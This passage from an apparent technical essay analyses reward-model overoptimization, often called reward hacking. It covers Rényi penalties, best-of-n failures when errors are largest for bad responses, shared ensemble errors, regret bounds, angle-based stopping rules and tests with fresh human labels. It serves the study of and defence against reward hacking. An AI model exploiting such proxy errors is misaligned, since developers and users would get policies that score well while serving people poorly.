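The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence near $\alpha = 1$ and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. But every penalty had the same weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi penalties were therefore stronger as well as different in form, so some of the benefit may come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

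They also proved a limit on how much average reward a policy can gain at a given Rényi divergence $D$. If the probability of a reward above $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$, the limit grows like $D^{1/\theta}$ for large $D$. That is $\sqrt D$ for tails like those of a normal distribution, $D$ for exponential tails and $D^2$ for $\theta = 1/2$. A developer who wants a budget that grows with drift therefore has to know the shape of the tail as well as a coefficient. The linear rule that Wang and colleagues use suits exponential tails. The theorem does not cover tails like $t^{-3}$, which are heavier than any of these.

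### When bad responses have the largest errors

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues showed that normal noise does no harm if it is independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for light-tailed errors under a KL penalty. Yet overoptimization occurs with reward models whose scores look light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suggested that this happens because the errors depend on the true reward.

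*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward model's errors are normal but their spread depends on the true reward, the true reward of the response picked by best-of-$n$ sampling approaches the level at which the errors vary most as $n$ grows. If the errors vary most for bad responses, choosing from more responses eventually does worse than choosing at random.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of responses are good, with a true reward of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rest are bad, and have a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of $n$ responses is good about 90 per cent of the time when $n = 10$, half the time when $n = 100$ and 1 per cent of the time when $n = 1{,}000$. This happens because a score of 2 is five standard deviations above average for a good response but only two for a bad one.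 In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

They then looked for such failures in real data, across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. Failures were rare, and all of them were in code generation. They also produced a failure by giving a reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and was 6 percentage points lower by $n = 256$. With the questions included, none of the reward models they tested showed a clear decline.

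These results are reassuring about moderate selection, but they are weak evidence about stronger optimisation. Gui and colleagues prove that if a defect affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, it changes the result of best-of-$n$ sampling by at most $n\delta$ times the range of true rewards. A defect in the top hundred-thousandth of scores would therefore hardly affect the result at $n = 256$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is about $\log n - 1$, so reaching the divergence of 32 in Wang and colleagues' experiment would take around $10^{14}$ responses. The comparison is rough, because reinforcement learning can also drift in ways that don't raise the score. But no collection of labelled responses is large enough to test a reward model that far into the tail of its scores.

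### Errors that reward models share

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members make different errors. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others, who found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but that their members could share failure modes. Eisenstein and others also found that taking the minimum of the members' scores could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members' errors were correlated.

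Suppose each of $K$ reward models has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The typical spread among the models, and the typical error of their mean, are

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.8$ and five models, the spread is 0.22 and the error of the mean is 0.46, so a set based on the spread would often be less than half the size it should be. With 100 models the spread is the same and the error is still 0.45, so adding models mainly gives a more precise estimate of a spread that understates the error.

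In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the five ensemble members had different architectures but learned from the same gold-labelled pairs. Subtracting their variance helped only slightly, and the ensembles still did worse than ordinary training. Shared errors would explain this, but so would the members' small size.

Training each member on a separate part of the data, as Barla and colleagues do, makes the members' sampling errors independent. It does not help with a bias toward longer responses that all the labellers share, because that bias appears in every part of the data. Barla and colleagues' guarantee rules out such a bias by assuming that the labels follow the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model.

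### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model can have low average error on its data distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret. They also showed that penalizing drift does not generally solve the problem.

Suppose the average error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$, and the least likely response has probability $p_{\min}$. A policy that always picks the response with the highest proxy reward then has a regret of at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. With three equally likely responses and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.03. But if a language model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of about 37 per cent, the whole response has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and the average error would have to be even smaller for the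 bound to be useful.

The methods of Huang and colleagues and of Barla and colleagues don't need the error to be small on every possible response, but the developer still has to know that the data cover a good policy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) proposed limiting the angle between the proxy and the true reward instead of the size of the error. It treats each reward as a vector and removes the parts that do not affect which policy is better. With one prompt, this means subtracting each reward vector's average from its entries. If the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, a policy change is sure to increase the true reward only if its direction is within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy. Training should stop when no such change remains.

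In the three-response example, the proxy rewards are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. The policy starts with a third of the probability on each response and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. At first it moves in the direction of the proxy, shifting probability from C to A and B until A has 57 per cent, B has 43 per cent and C has none. After that, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by moving probability from B to A, which is at an angle of 76 degrees to the proxy. This move is safe only if the true reward is within 14 degrees of the proxy.

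If A is really worth 0.3, the true reward is at an angle of 65 degrees. A developer who knew this would stop at the 57–43 split and get 0.51, compared with 0.43 at the start and 0.30 for A alone. If the scores were right, stopping there would reduce the reward by only 0.09. The rule also works with a poor estimate of the angle here, since any assumed angle between 14 and 90 degrees gives the same policy.

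But a developer who assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees would choose A alone and get no warning from the rule. Like the radius, the angle depends on the unknown true reward. If all the ensemble members overrate A, the angles between them would not reveal how far the true reward lies from them.

### Refuting a reward set with fresh labels

A developer could directly test whether the true reward lies outside the set by collecting human labels on the trained policy's own responses. As in model invalidation for control systems, the developer would check whether any reward in the set could explain those labels, allowing for random variation in them. If none could, the developer should reject the set.

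Suppose again that A is worth 0.3, so people prefer A to B only 38 per cent of the time. With a total budget of $d$, the lowest reward gap between A and B in the set is $0.2 - d$. The table shows how many new comparisons a developer would need for an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the set, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a correct one.

| Budget $d$ | Lowest rate of preferring A in the set | Comparisons needed |
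|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 52% | about 70 |
| 0.5 | 43% | about 650 |
| 0.7 | 38% | no number is enough |

Rejecting a set that only just excludes the true reward takes many more labels than rejecting one that misses it by a wide margin. A set with a budget of 0.7 includes the true reward, so the test should not reject it.

A language model rarely gives the same response twice, so a real test would pool many prompts. Suppose the trained policy's response scores 2.5 points higher than the reference policy's on each of 400 prompts. The proxy then predicts that people will prefer the trained policy's response 92 per cent of the time. Suppose they prefer it only 60 per cent of the time. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 64 per cent, which corresponds to a true reward gap of less than 0.58 points. The labels would therefore rule out every set that allows an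 error of less than 1.9 points in the gap.

Repeating the test during training would show how the minimum radius grows. If the labels implied an error of at least 0.5 at a KL divergence of 4 and at least 1.9 at a divergence of 16, the minimum radius would be growing by about 0.12 per unit of KL. Human labels would then provide the evidence that Wang and colleagues got from a gold model.

A check for unusual responses, which needs no labels, can show when to run the test. Miao and colleagues also use their feature distance to calculate how unlikely a response would be under the reference policy, and flag it if that probability is below, for example, 1 per cent. If training raises the share of flagged responses well above 1 per cent, the developer can stop early or collect more labels. But an unfamiliar response may be an improvement, so flags alone cannot refute a reward set. The developer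 should also label a random sample of all the policy's responses, because the flagged ones do not represent its average performance.

The test relies on the Bradley–Terry model as well as the rewards. If the fresh labellers answer more randomly than the original ones, their preferences will be closer to even, and the gaps will look too small even if the proxy ranks every pair correctly. A win rate below 50 per cent is stronger evidence, because extra randomness alone cannot reverse a preference. Asking several labellers about some of the same pairs would help measure how consistent they are.

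A set that passes may still be too small for responses that the sample missed. If 400 labelled responses contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent. The result also applies only to the policy that produced the responses. Another round of training could make errors more common that were too rare to appear in this sample.

Fresh labels also do not reveal a bias that the new labellers share with the old ones, such as the preference for length that raised A's score. Even a set with a radius of zero would then pass a test against those labels. Reviewers with more time, or with the means to check the facts, might judge A differently.
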